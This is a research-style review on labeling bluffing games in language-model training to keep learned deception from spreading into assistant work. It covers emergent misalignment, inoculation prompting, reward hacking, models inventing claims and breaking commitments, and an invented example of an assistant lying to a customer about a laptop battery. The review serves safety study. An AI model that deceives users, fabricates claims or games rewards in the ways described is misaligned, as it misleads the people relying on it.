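# Labeling competitive and bluffing episodes as games to contain learned deception

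## Why bluffing in training games might need a label

A game label is a short passage in a language model's training prompt that identifies the task as a game and sets out which deceptive moves the rules allow. Developers might use one when training a model on poker, Diplomacy, negotiation or social deduction games such as Werewolf, where players often win by misleading others. The label is meant to let the model learn to bluff in these games without also learning to deceive people who may later rely on it for answers about medicines, leases or refunds.

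Whether this labeling works is mostly an open question. The reasons to think it might work come largely from experiments that didn't involve games, and they are easier to understand after seeing how training on a game changes a model.

### How a language model learns from a game

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, called the prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, picks one, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, a program or another model gives it a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. An episode is one complete run of a task, from first prompt to reward. A bluffing episode is one in which misleading another player can raise the reward.

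Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models this way on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker in which good play includes sometimes betting on the worst card. The model receives the state of the game and its seat, writes out some reasoning and a move, and the turn passes. Nothing earns reward until the game ends, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The algorithm then computes

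A = R − b

where R is the player's reward and b is a running average of what that seat in that game usually earns. If the seat averages 0.2, a win counts for 0.8 and a loss for −1.2. A positive A raises the probability of everything the player wrote during the episode, reasoning included, and a negative A lowers it. A win by bluffing and a win by holding the better card produce the same R.

The same model played both sides of these games, an arrangement called self-play. The developer doesn't have to find opponents, and the opponent improves exactly as fast as the player. Against a fixed opponent, Liu and colleagues' model went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, which the researchers interpreted as the model exploiting a static target. In self-play, the win rate against a slightly earlier copy stayed close to 50% throughout.

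*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play to the group game Werewolf. A few players are secretly werewolves, the rest are villagers, and everyone votes after each round to eliminate somebody. The werewolves know one another, and they win once the villagers no longer outnumber them. One small model played every player. Winners got a reward of 1 and losers got 0, with a discount for anyone eliminated early. In one transcript, a werewolf poses as the Seer, a villager with special knowledge, and announces, "I'm the last Seer eliminating Werewolf Player 7." With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

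Concealment appeared in 59% of interactions for werewolves who survived to the end of the game, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. This comparison doesn't measure how much more the model lied after training than before. Recent work still trains models to play such games. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) directly rewards models for reading and influencing other players, and uses the win rate to check whether the learned behaviour helps.

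### One set of weights, two jobs

When a developer adds poker to a model's training, the game updates change the same weights as the updates from coding, mathematics and ordinary conversation. When the model is later used as an assistant, it runs on those weights with a different prompt.

Much of the appeal of training on games is that habits learned there can carry over to other tasks. Liu and colleagues' games contained no mathematics problems, yet one model's average over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Working through a problem case by case appeared in 72% of the late game transcripts they examined and 71% of the mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of the transcripts but only 28% of the solutions. So some habits transfer almost fully and others only partly, and some unwelcome habits can probably transfer too.

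Older game-playing systems did not raise this worry. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) discusses Solly, an agent that plays a reduced form of Liar's Poker at an elite human level. Solly bluffs through its bids, but it can only produce bids and challenges, so it has no means of misleading anyone about matters outside the game.

A language model trained to bluff in games might also deceive people outside them. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of Werewolf episodes, and it learns to win votes by claiming inside knowledge it lacks, such as "I checked Player 7 last night". A shop then uses the model to advise customers, with a sales target in its prompt. When a customer asks whether a refurbished laptop still has its original battery, the model has no record of the battery, but it replies that it has checked the service history and the battery is new. This report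 uses "spillover" to mean behaviour learned in game training that appears in ordinary assistant work. The lie to the customer differs from the lie in Werewolf because the customer never agreed to play a game.

### Why permission might matter

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) makes it more plausible that a narrow habit could spread this far. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce supplied answers rather than learning by trial and error. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans. The rate was 0% for the original model and about 50% for the later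 GPT-4.1 after the same training. Broad harmful behaviour after narrow training of this kind is called emergent misalignment. In a control that is highly relevant to games, the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, say for teaching purposes, and the same code produced no similar effect. Betley and colleagues concluded that the spread depends on the intent the examples imply as well as their content.

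Bluffs are rarely as harmful as a security hole, but training examples may not need to be harmful to cause misalignment. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned models on false but innocuous answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly a model disbelieved its training answers, the more misaligned it became. For models trained on mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more blatantly wrong. A model playing a werewolf and claiming to be the Seer is in a comparable position, since its prompt contains its real role. The comparison is limited because the study again used supervised training, and its examples did not include a game that would explain the false answers.

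Inoculation prompting turns Betley and colleagues' control into a method. The developer requests or permits the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then removes that text at deployment, and the behaviour appears less by default. *Inoculation prompting*, a post announcing two papers on the technique, describes a set of programming solutions that all cheat by hard-coding the answers to the tests. Training on them teaches a model to cheat, but less so if the prompts ask for code that works only on the given test. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but answered in English once the line was removed. They also placed "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before three datasets that cause emergent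 misalignment. Misalignment fell sharply in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour, which is roughly what a developer would want from bluffing practice.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes an experiment in which training the company's Claude model to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and talk of world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training removed these wider effects. To explain why this might happen, the paper compares a child who learns to bully with a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. The two may practise the same lines, but only the first is learning something about how to treat classmates.

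A game label is meant to make a model treat bluffing as part of a role, the way a child treats lines in a school play. Some evidence suggests that playing a role and changing character also differ inside models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that training on a role left a model's internal representation of truth nearly unchanged, while emergent misalignment altered it considerably. Still, the analogy with children is only a reason to test game labels experimentally.

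In practice the label is a few sentences. Here is an invented Werewolf prompt without one:

> You are Player 4. You and Player 6 are werewolves, and the five villagers do not know this. Speak to the group before the vote. Your side must survive.

And with one:

> You are Player 4. You and Player 6 are werewolves, and the five villagers do not know this. Speak to the group before the vote. Your side must survive. This is a game of Werewolf, and all players have accepted its rules. You may lie about your role and about what you saw at night. This permission covers only moves in the game.

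The task and the reward are the same in both versions. Anyone who has heard of Werewolf can tell that even the first version describes a game, so the label mainly adds permission to bluff and a limit on that permission. The label would add more in a negotiation over a used car, because such a prompt might contain nothing that distinguishes the exercise from a real sale.

Simply forbidding lying may not work, since one experiment suggests that prohibitions hold up poorly when the reward favors breaking them. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics before training them to persuade. Unacceptable tactics dropped at first, by 6% in one model and 14% in another, but returned as training continued. The models sometimes identified a tactic as prohibited in their written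 reasoning just before using it. Such training rewards models for breaking an instruction, in addition to whatever it teaches them about lying. Explicitly permitting bluffs avoids rewarding disobedience, though the bluffs themselves are still rewarded.

### Three separate questions

The case for a label depends on three claims, any of which could be false. Training on bluffing games might not make a model deceptive outside them, so no label would be needed. It might spread deception that a label fails to reduce. Or the label might work in ordinary conversation, but the model might misjudge where the label permits bluffing.

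A literature search in December 2026 found no published experiment that trains a model on bluffing games with and without a game label and then measures its honesty outside games. Liu and colleagues tested reasoning and play in other games, and Jiang and colleagues judged their Werewolf model by its conduct and win rate in Werewolf. All three claims therefore rest on indirect evidence, some of it more closely related than the rest.

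Wei and colleagues come nearest to showing whether game training spreads deception. Their models played the prosecutor in cases from London's Old Bailey court, and the reward was the shift in a simulated juror's stated probability of conviction. The prosecutor was supposed to argue from a fixed list of evidence. Against a stubborn juror, the models invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Invention also increased in two settings absent from training, a seller persuading a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. In those settings, the number of invented claims more than doubled for the larger of the two main models.

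That is spread from one domain to another, and the nutritionist is uncomfortably similar to the shop assistant with the laptop. But all three settings cast the model as a persuader, so they don't show what happens when a user asks an ordinary question and the model has nobody to win over. Some of the invented claims were also mistakes. As training progressed, the models became worse at recognising fabricated claims, even outside the courtroom role. Permission to bluff may not help with a false claim that the model believes.

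**Does a label reduce the spread?** The evidence is indirect. The teaching-purposes control and Tan and colleagues' inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment, but in supervised training on code and other non-game data. Anthropic's result with Claude concerns reward hacking, meaning reward earned by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. In poker, bluffing is the intended task, so a label that calls it legitimate is accurate, whereas "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is a fiction used for its effect. This difference could make a game label work better than the prompts in these experiments, or it could mean that bluffing needs less protection to begin with. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested inoculation against misalignment that comes from training on falsehoods.

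The related evidence is least reassuring on whether the model can recognise where the label applies. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained with inoculation prompts could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training text. Prompts of a similar form set off the behaviour even when they meant the opposite. The teaching-purposes control had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on it appeared well behaved until the test questions included cues from the training prompts. Training on the model's own outputs reduced the problem but did not remove it. None of these experiments involved games, but they raise the possibility that a customer who writes "please be straight with me, this isn't a game" would supply a cue that brings the bluffing back.

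## Choosing which game episodes to label

Whether a game's training episodes need a label depends on which behaviour earns the reward, and the game's name is a poor guide to that. A game called "poker" may allow only bets and folds, or it may also let the players talk. One called "negotiation" may involve dividing tokens, or persuading a buyer that a car has never been in an accident.

A developer needs some way to decide which games to label. Permission to lie is meaningless in noughts and crosses, where there is nothing to lie about. Dubiński and colleagues also found that training text can later act as a cue for bad behaviour, which is a reason to use sentences granting that permission sparingly.

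### Auditing a task

A developer can start auditing a game by listing what each player knows that the others don't, how the players communicate, and what determines the final reward. The developer then asks whether a player who never misled anyone could earn as much reward as one who did. If not, the misleading usually takes one of four forms: a bet that suggests a better hand, a false statement, a broken promise, or pressure on another player's judgment, which may involve no falsehood. The last three could do more damage if they become habits, because an assistant rarely bets but constantly makes statements, promises and recommendations.

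The rules only show what could earn reward, so the developer also needs transcripts to see what the model does. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark built on Werewolf, keeps full logs and attaches deception labels to individual statements, some from the speaker and some from the other players. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), He, Li and colleagues used a separate language model as the labeller. It read each speech with every player's role and private information in view, and had to support each label with a quotation. The researchers discarded a label if its quotation did not appear word for word in the speech, which happened 68 times in 19,798. Without the private information, a labeller can't tell a lie from a mistake, such as a villager accusing the wrong person in good faith.

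Deception can also enter through training material unrelated to the reward. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first trained their Werewolf model on examples that included experts' tips for impersonating the Seer and misleading villagers. They then judged its speeches partly by the votes that followed, assuming that a player who was voted out had probably spoken badly. A developer who looked only at who won would miss both the tips and the use of votes to judge speeches.

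### A bluff with no false sentence

Kuhn poker is small enough to work out in full. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put in an ante of 1 chip and receive one card. The first player either bets 1 more chip or checks, which means passing without betting. After a bet, the second player either calls, by matching the chip, or folds and loses the ante. After a check, the second player either checks too or bets, and if they bet, the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

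An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Kuhn poker has a family of them. In one, the first player always bets the King, always checks the Queen, and bets the Jack one time in three. Each card turns up a third of the time, so the chances of the two kinds of bet are

King: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3

Jack: 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

and the share of bets that are bluffs is

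(1/9) ÷ (1/3 + 1/9) = 1/4

To see why this rate works, suppose the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet. The Queen beats the Jack and loses to the King, and the chance of a bluff is still one in four. Folding costs 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against a bluff and loses 2 against the King:

1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × (−2) = −1

Calling and folding come out the same, so the second player has no way to exploit the bluffs. In equilibrium this player calls with the Queen one time in three and always calls with the King. For the first player, a bluff with the Jack then succeeds only if the opponent has the Queen (one half) and folds it (two thirds), which is one time in three:

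1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−2) = −1

Checking the Jack also loses 1 chip. If the first player never bluffed, the opponent could safely fold every Queen to a bet, and the King would win only the ante. If the first player bet every Jack, half of all bets would be bluffs, and calling with the Queen would break even on average instead of losing 1 chip.

Good play therefore requires bets that hide a bad card. Yet a bet only commits a chip to the pot, whatever the card is. In this equilibrium the second player has no false beliefs, since they correctly put the chance that a bet is a bluff at one in four.

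In a Kuhn poker transcript from SPIRAL, the self-play project of Liu and colleagues, the model writes in its reasoning that it holds the Jack and that betting "might exploit their aggressive calling pattern". The strategy is mistaken, since a bluff profits when the opponent folds, but the reasoning is honest about the card. The opponent receives only the move. If the model wins, training reinforces the plan to conceal the Jack along with the bet, so Kuhn poker does include some practice at misleading an opponent, though none at saying false things to one.

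### Lies, promises and prices

In the game Werewolf, by contrast, the werewolves have to talk. He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games, with a reward that depended on winning or losing. Before training, the players with something to hide stated a known falsehood in 20% of their speeches and accused somebody they knew to be innocent in 17%. After 180 steps of reinforcement learning, known falsehoods fell to 8% and accusations of the innocent rose to 34%. An accusation such as "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious" is much harder to disprove than a false claim about last night's events, which the next player to speak may be able to refute.

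Those falsehood figures exclude Undercover, a game in which players describe a secret word and the hidden players have a slightly different one. After the same training, the hidden player in Undercover copied the other side's description in half of its speeches. Villagers in Werewolf became more candid, with the Seer announcing its inspection results more often, up from 35% to 63% over the reinforcement learning stage. The same win-or-lose reward encouraged false descriptions in one role, insinuation in another and candour in a third, so an audit has to check each role separately.

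In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously. Agreements are not binding, so the game's distinctive risk is broken promises. CICERO, which Meta's researchers presented in 2022, was the first AI system to play Diplomacy at a human level. It combined a language model with a separate planning algorithm, so an auditor can check whether a message matches the planned move or contradicts it. A single model that learns both negotiation and moves from the game's final result has no separate planner to inspect.

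The auditor can instead ask the model for a plan. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had models write a private plan, then make a public announcement, then act. If the action contradicts the announcement, the model has broken a commitment, and it did so deliberately if the private plan already described the contradiction. The researchers acknowledge that the plan is itself text from the model and may not reflect how it reached its decision.

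Price negotiation is harder to classify. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model to buy products from a simulated seller. When the two agree on a price P, the reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's private budget and C is the seller's private cost. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a deal at $45 earns 0.25 and a deal at $35 earns 0.75. Walking away earns 0, and offering more than the budget ends the episode with −1.

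The formula doesn't require a lie, since the buyer could offer $35 and say no more. But in the researchers' example of a valid turn, the hidden reasoning mentions a $50 budget while the message to the seller reads "I can only do $35". People often say this sort of thing when bargaining, and few would call it fraud. It is also very close to a shop assistant telling a customer that a price is the lowest available when it isn't.

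### What the training teaches

Developers have reasons to keep such tasks. Training on Kuhn poker alone produced most of SPIRAL's gain in reasoning. The model averaged 43.4% after training on poker only, compared with 44.5% after training on all three games. A developer who mainly wants better reasoning might get most of the gain from a game that involves no false statements. The gains were much smaller for models that had already received more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek went from 60.4% to 61.8%.

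SPIRAL also included a test on Truth and Deception, a game absent from training. In it, one player tries to steer another towards a false statement and away from a true one. Against a fixed opponent, the win rate rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. But a model trained only on noughts and crosses reached 79.9%, so most of the improvement probably came from general skill at following a game, and little from practice at bluffing.

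How much deception a model learns also depends on whether it learns the game at all. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* covered six games, including Werewolf, Avalon and Secret Hitler, and several models of 4 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, GLM, Llama and DeepSeek families. Results were erratic when the reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, and in Spyfall it stayed roughly flat. A win can follow from a good speech, an opponent's blunder or luck, and the reward is the same in each case.

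More specific rewards worked better. When the researchers rewarded correct guesses about who was on which side in Avalon, one model's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. Guessing sides takes skill at reading people but involves no deception. The researchers also rewarded influence over votes. In One Night Werewolf, a player called the Minion knows who the werewolf is and tries to protect them. The reward depended on whether other players voted for an innocent person the Minion had chosen. The share of votes for that person rose by 28.7% for one model and only 2.1% for another. In Avalon, rewarding a model for swaying votes on a proposed team produced gains for all five models, between 10.6% and 21.3%.

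The Minion's reward is about as direct an incentive to mislead as a training task can have. The researchers warn that rewarding persuasion alone can increase a model's influence without making what it says any truer. As an alternative, they combined rewards for reading and influence, and trained a model to play the whole villager side in nine-player Werewolf. It won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine different models playing the werewolves. A developer who wants social skill can apparently get much of it by training a model in roles that benefit from finding the truth.

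He and colleagues had steadier results with a simple win-or-lose reward. Their model's win rate on the three training games rose from 57% to 81%, and all ten repeat runs with a lighter version of the method also improved. They first had the model imitate winning turns, and they played each starting position eight times so they could compare wins and losses directly. It is unclear which of these differences mattered. For an auditor, this means that a model can learn very little from a reward in one setup and a great deal from the same reward in another.

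Before training, the negotiating buyer opened with offers close to its full budget. Within about 12 iterations, it had switched to very low opening offers, which led to a period of deadlock. It only later learned to support low offers with persuasion.

None of this shows whether the models became less honest with users. The social deduction study measured role inference, voting, win rates and human ratings of play. Liu, Chen and colleagues tracked the buyer's reward, savings, opening offers, completed deals and budget violations. A buyer could do well on all of these measures while lying in every message.

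### Does dishonesty spread without a label?

He et al. tested honesty outside the game, so their results are the most direct evidence so far on spillover from bluffing games. They used AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which the model has an incentive to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. Another model played the human and judged the answers across 290 conversations.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
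|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winning turns | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Outright falsehoods halved, contrary to a simple theory of spillover, but reinforcement learning didn't produce significantly more truthful answers. Partial lies, meaning concealment and equivocation, replaced the falsehoods, much as insinuation replaced refutable claims inside the games. A customer who asks about a faulty zip and hears a warm description of the lining is still misled, and may find it harder to complain.

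I don't think this shows that bluffing games are safe. The model already lied outright in 62% of conversations before training, so it had limited room to get worse. Imitation may have helped because the model copied the manner of the larger models that supplied the winning turns. The prompts also stated the rules of each game, so the training episodes were already recognisable as games. The runs never removed the rules from the prompt or varied whether it explicitly permitted lying.

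The outlook is worse in supervised training, where a few bad examples can have a large effect. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed incorrect medical advice into an ordinary instruction-following dataset. They measured honesty by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to say something else. When bad advice made up 1% of the mix, honesty scores fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, relative to the original models. Results were less consistent in a second test, where Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with no bad advice, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%.

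The study weakens the argument that the audit can be skipped because bluffing episodes make up too little of the training data to matter, although it looked at wrong medical advice rather than bluffing.

Competition for an audience creates incentives closer to those in games. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the winners. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material.

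In this study, misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose by 57%, but only from 0.91% of pitches to 1.43%. Disinformation in the other model's social media posts fell. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with audiences defined by demographics instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation showed no average change. They looked for harm only within the tasks they trained on, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model trained to sell watch cases becomes less honest about anything else, even though the paper's subtitle uses the term "emergent misalignment".

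Other evidence suggests that dishonesty depends heavily on the situation. Shi and colleagues ran three models, without further training, through six games of ten rounds each. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its commitments in a game about splitting a restaurant bill and 15.3% in one where the group's reward depends on the member who works least. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama-4-Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. Some of the broken commitments were harmless. In the restaurant game, Llama's players kept announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones, which left the group better off.

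These results make it less likely that a model has one general level of dishonesty that a few poker hands would raise everywhere. They are only partly reassuring, because a real deployment could have the same incentives as the restaurant game. *Four Bridges* (2026) reports deception rates from 6% to 100% across frontier models in a single game built to elicit deception. Two methods for making models more honest, both developed elsewhere, also reduced deception in that game, so it is at least plausible that dishonesty learned in a game can carry over to other settings.

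The clearest harm in these studies comes from training on material that resembles an assistant's real work, such as medical advice and sales pitches. There is less evidence on recognisable parlour games, and it is more mixed. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that resemblance causes the harm, but resemblance is a sensible basis for deciding which tasks to examine first.

### Label, redesign or leave

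A label suits a task in which deception is a legitimate part of the game and the other players have accepted that, as in Werewolf and Diplomacy. It doesn't suit writing campaign messages, because voters have not agreed to any rules, and calling the exercise a game would mislead the model about what it is practising. For such tasks, the developer should change the reward instead. El and Zou's results suggest that adding an instruction to be truthful won't be enough.

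Negotiation probably needs both a penalty and a label. The training environment already has access to the buyer's budget and penalises offers above it, so it could also penalise false claims about that budget while leaving the buyer free to keep the figure private. The model might learn to mislead in ways the check can't catch, much as He and colleagues' players moved from false claims to insinuation. A label could cover the concealment that remains.

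Auditing every game in a large collection is impractical. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, used a language model to write 26 new games and expanded the collection into 336 variants. All of them come from three templates: placing marks on a grid, betting with hidden cards, and negotiating with private valuations. Each template fixes how the game assigns reward and what hidden information each player sees. A developer could audit the three templates and then check a sample of the variants whose rules differ.

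The recommendations below are judgments from this indirect evidence, since nobody has compared the options experimentally.

| Task | What earns reward | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses and other games with nothing hidden | Better moves | Leave |
| Working out hidden roles from a transcript | Accurate beliefs about other players | Leave |
| Kuhn poker with moves only | Bets that conceal a weak card, with no false statements | Leave, but label if players can also talk |
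| Werewolf, Avalon and similar games | False claims about roles, and accusations against innocent players | Label |
| Diplomacy | Useful alliances, including promises the player later breaks | Label, and compare plans with promises |
| Steering other players' votes | Influence, whether or not the argument is true | Redesign to reward accurate reading as well, then label any deception that remains |
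| Price negotiation | A better price, which false claims about a budget can help secure | Redesign to penalise false claims, then label |
| Sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts | Approval from an audience that has not agreed to a game | Redesign |

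## How a label could keep bluffing inside the game

Suppose a developer labels the Werewolf episodes in a training mix as games and changes nothing else. The reward still favours bluffing, and the updates still change the weights the model will later use to answer a customer's question about a laptop battery. For the label to help, the few sentences it adds to the prompt have to affect what the model learns to do when they are missing.

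There are three main explanations of how a label could keep bluffing inside the game, and each implies that different labels would work. The first is that the label gets the model to bluff before any training, which leaves less for training to change. A good label would then be one that an untrained model readily acts on. The second is that the label changes what a bluff implies about the character the model is playing. The label would then have to make bluffing something an honest player would do. The third is that the model learns to bluff only when it sees the label, because the label was always present when bluffing was rewarded. Any fixed text could then work, even text unrelated to games.

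### Less left for training to change

In supervised fine-tuning, the more probable the model already finds an answer, the less training on it changes the weights. Tan and colleagues use this to explain inoculation prompting. If the prompt already makes the behaviour likely, the training answers are less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt the behaviour everywhere.

Their experiment with Spanish answers in capital letters shows this most clearly, because the two habits are easy to tell apart. When the training prompt told the model to speak Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English. When the training prompt was "You always capitalize your responses", it learned to answer in Spanish with almost no capitals. Without either prompt, it picked up both habits. The training answers were the same each time, and the model carried over whichever habit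 the prompt had not asked for.

A second experiment is closer to a developer's situation because only part of the data had a prompt. Half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. With no prompt on either half, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time after training and in French about 40%. When the researchers added an instruction to answer in Spanish to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. A mix of labelled Werewolf episodes and unlabelled customer conversations has the same structure, with bluffing in place of Spanish and honesty in place of French.

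Tan and colleagues' results on emergent misalignment apply less directly to bluffing than they first appear to. One of the three datasets contained only harmless, eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it still caused some misalignment, and the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still reduced it, which is encouraging for a behaviour as mild as bluffing. But the prompt described general malice and reduced only that. The models kept their narrow habits, such as writing insecure code. The Spanish experiment is more relevant to a developer who wants to confine the lying itself to the game, because its prompt named the habit that later disappeared.

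The content of the prompt evidently mattered in these tests, since meaningless prompts did little. In the tests with insecure code, a prompt mentioning subtle errors in the model's code reduced misalignment, but a nonsense string did not, and neither did a very similar prompt that mentioned only writing code for users.

Some of that content can come from earlier training. Tan and colleagues taught the small model Qwen2.5-7B that a character named Alice speaks German and one named Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice", and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made it answer in German as Bob. A similar test with capital letters gave a weaker effect for Alice, so learned associations don't always work this well. Still, models have read a lot about Werewolf, so the name alone may already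 help link bluffing to the game, as a label would. A model would have no such associations with an invented negotiation game.

One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Tan and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. Fine-tuning the model on those numbers, without the instruction, raised the rate at which it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Adding a prompt about hating owls during training prevented the increase, but a prompt about loving birds did not. An instruction to hate owls should not make a model more likely to favour them, so the mention of owls itself seems to have mattered. If bluffing works similarly, a label's mention of lying could have an effect separate from the permission it gives.

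These experiments used only supervised training. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the bluffs itself, and the update depends on whether they win. A label that encourages bluffing therefore also increases the number of bluffs that can be reinforced. The Spanish experiment had no equivalent effect.

### What a bluff implies about the player

According to the persona selection model, which Anthropic set out in 2026, language models first learn to continue text by and about a huge range of people and fictional characters. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users talk to. Each training episode is evidence about the Assistant because it bears on the question "What sort of character would say y in response to x?"

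This explains some odd results. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, because a person who used those names would probably have lived in the nineteenth century. In the same way, someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is probably not a decent person, though someone who writes the same code for a teacher who asked for it may well be.

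A game label would have to make a lie much weaker evidence that the Assistant is a liar, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is honest and a 1% probability that it is a habitual liar. In an ordinary sale, an honest character lies 1% of the time and a habitual liar 50%. One lie in training therefore multiplies the odds of "liar" by 50, from 1:99 to 50:99, or a probability of about 34%. In a labelled Werewolf game, an honest player in the werewolf role might lie in 50% of speeches and a habitual liar in 60%. One lie then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, which raises the probability to about 1.2%.

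The difference is large, but small factors compound. After 25 such lies, the odds of "liar" have grown by a factor of about 95 (1.2 to the power of 25), making it nearly as likely as "honest". A real model doesn't keep a tally like this, and truthful speeches would push the odds back. But a training run contains thousands of episodes, so a label that removes most but not all of the suspicion might only slow the change. If this explanation is right, a label works best when an honest player would bluff just as much as a dishonest one, and it would do nothing for conduct the game doesn't excuse, such as a werewolf player threatening to leak another player's private messages.

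The effect of "You are a malicious, evil assistant" seems harder to explain this way, because the prompt describes an evil character. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt accounts for the malice in the answers, so the model attributes it to a character the prompt created rather than to the ordinary Assistant. A game label could work in either way, by giving the Assistant a good reason to bluff or by attributing the bluffing to another character, such as Player 4.

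Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, provide evidence for the second route. They fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and reward hacking. Each behaviour was paired with 15 different system prompts, which gave 120 trained models. For each one they computed

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

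so that a model which mentioned goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 30% elsewhere would score 60. They also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state as an assistant, before any fine-tuning. The further a prompt moved it, the narrower the learned behaviour tended to be, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Goblins learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely.

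This suggests that a label beginning "You are a helpful assistant playing a game" could be worse at containing bluffing than one that casts the model as a werewolf from the first line. Nobody has tested this with games, and the four behaviours were much simpler than playing Werewolf.

Training order may matter too. Zhao and colleagues first trained a goblin habit into models with no system prompt, then trained the same habit under other prompts, and narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8. In another test, they trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt much as it did by default. The reward hacking it then learned under that prompt was no longer narrow, with the score falling from 18.5 to −0.1. A label that keeps bluffing contained early in training could therefore lose some of its effect if later training makes the game persona more like the ordinary assistant.

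### Any fixed text can become a cue

Conditionalization means learning to behave a certain way only when some feature of the training context is present. If a sentence appears in every bluffing episode and nowhere else, the model can learn to bluff when it sees that sentence, even if the sentence doesn't give it permission to bluff and its character doesn't change.

To find out how much of inoculation prompting works this way, researchers repeated seven earlier set-ups with two added controls. In one, they replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In the other, they reworded the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways, keeping its meaning, so that no single phrase could become the cue.

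Both controls had an effect. In one set-up, the training answers were playful and in French, and the prompt asked for playfulness so that only the French would carry over. A fixed prompt suppressed the French as well. Rewording it brought most of the French back, while playfulness rose only slightly. Irrelevant prompts also partly or entirely suppressed some habits, even though they asked for neither French nor playfulness.

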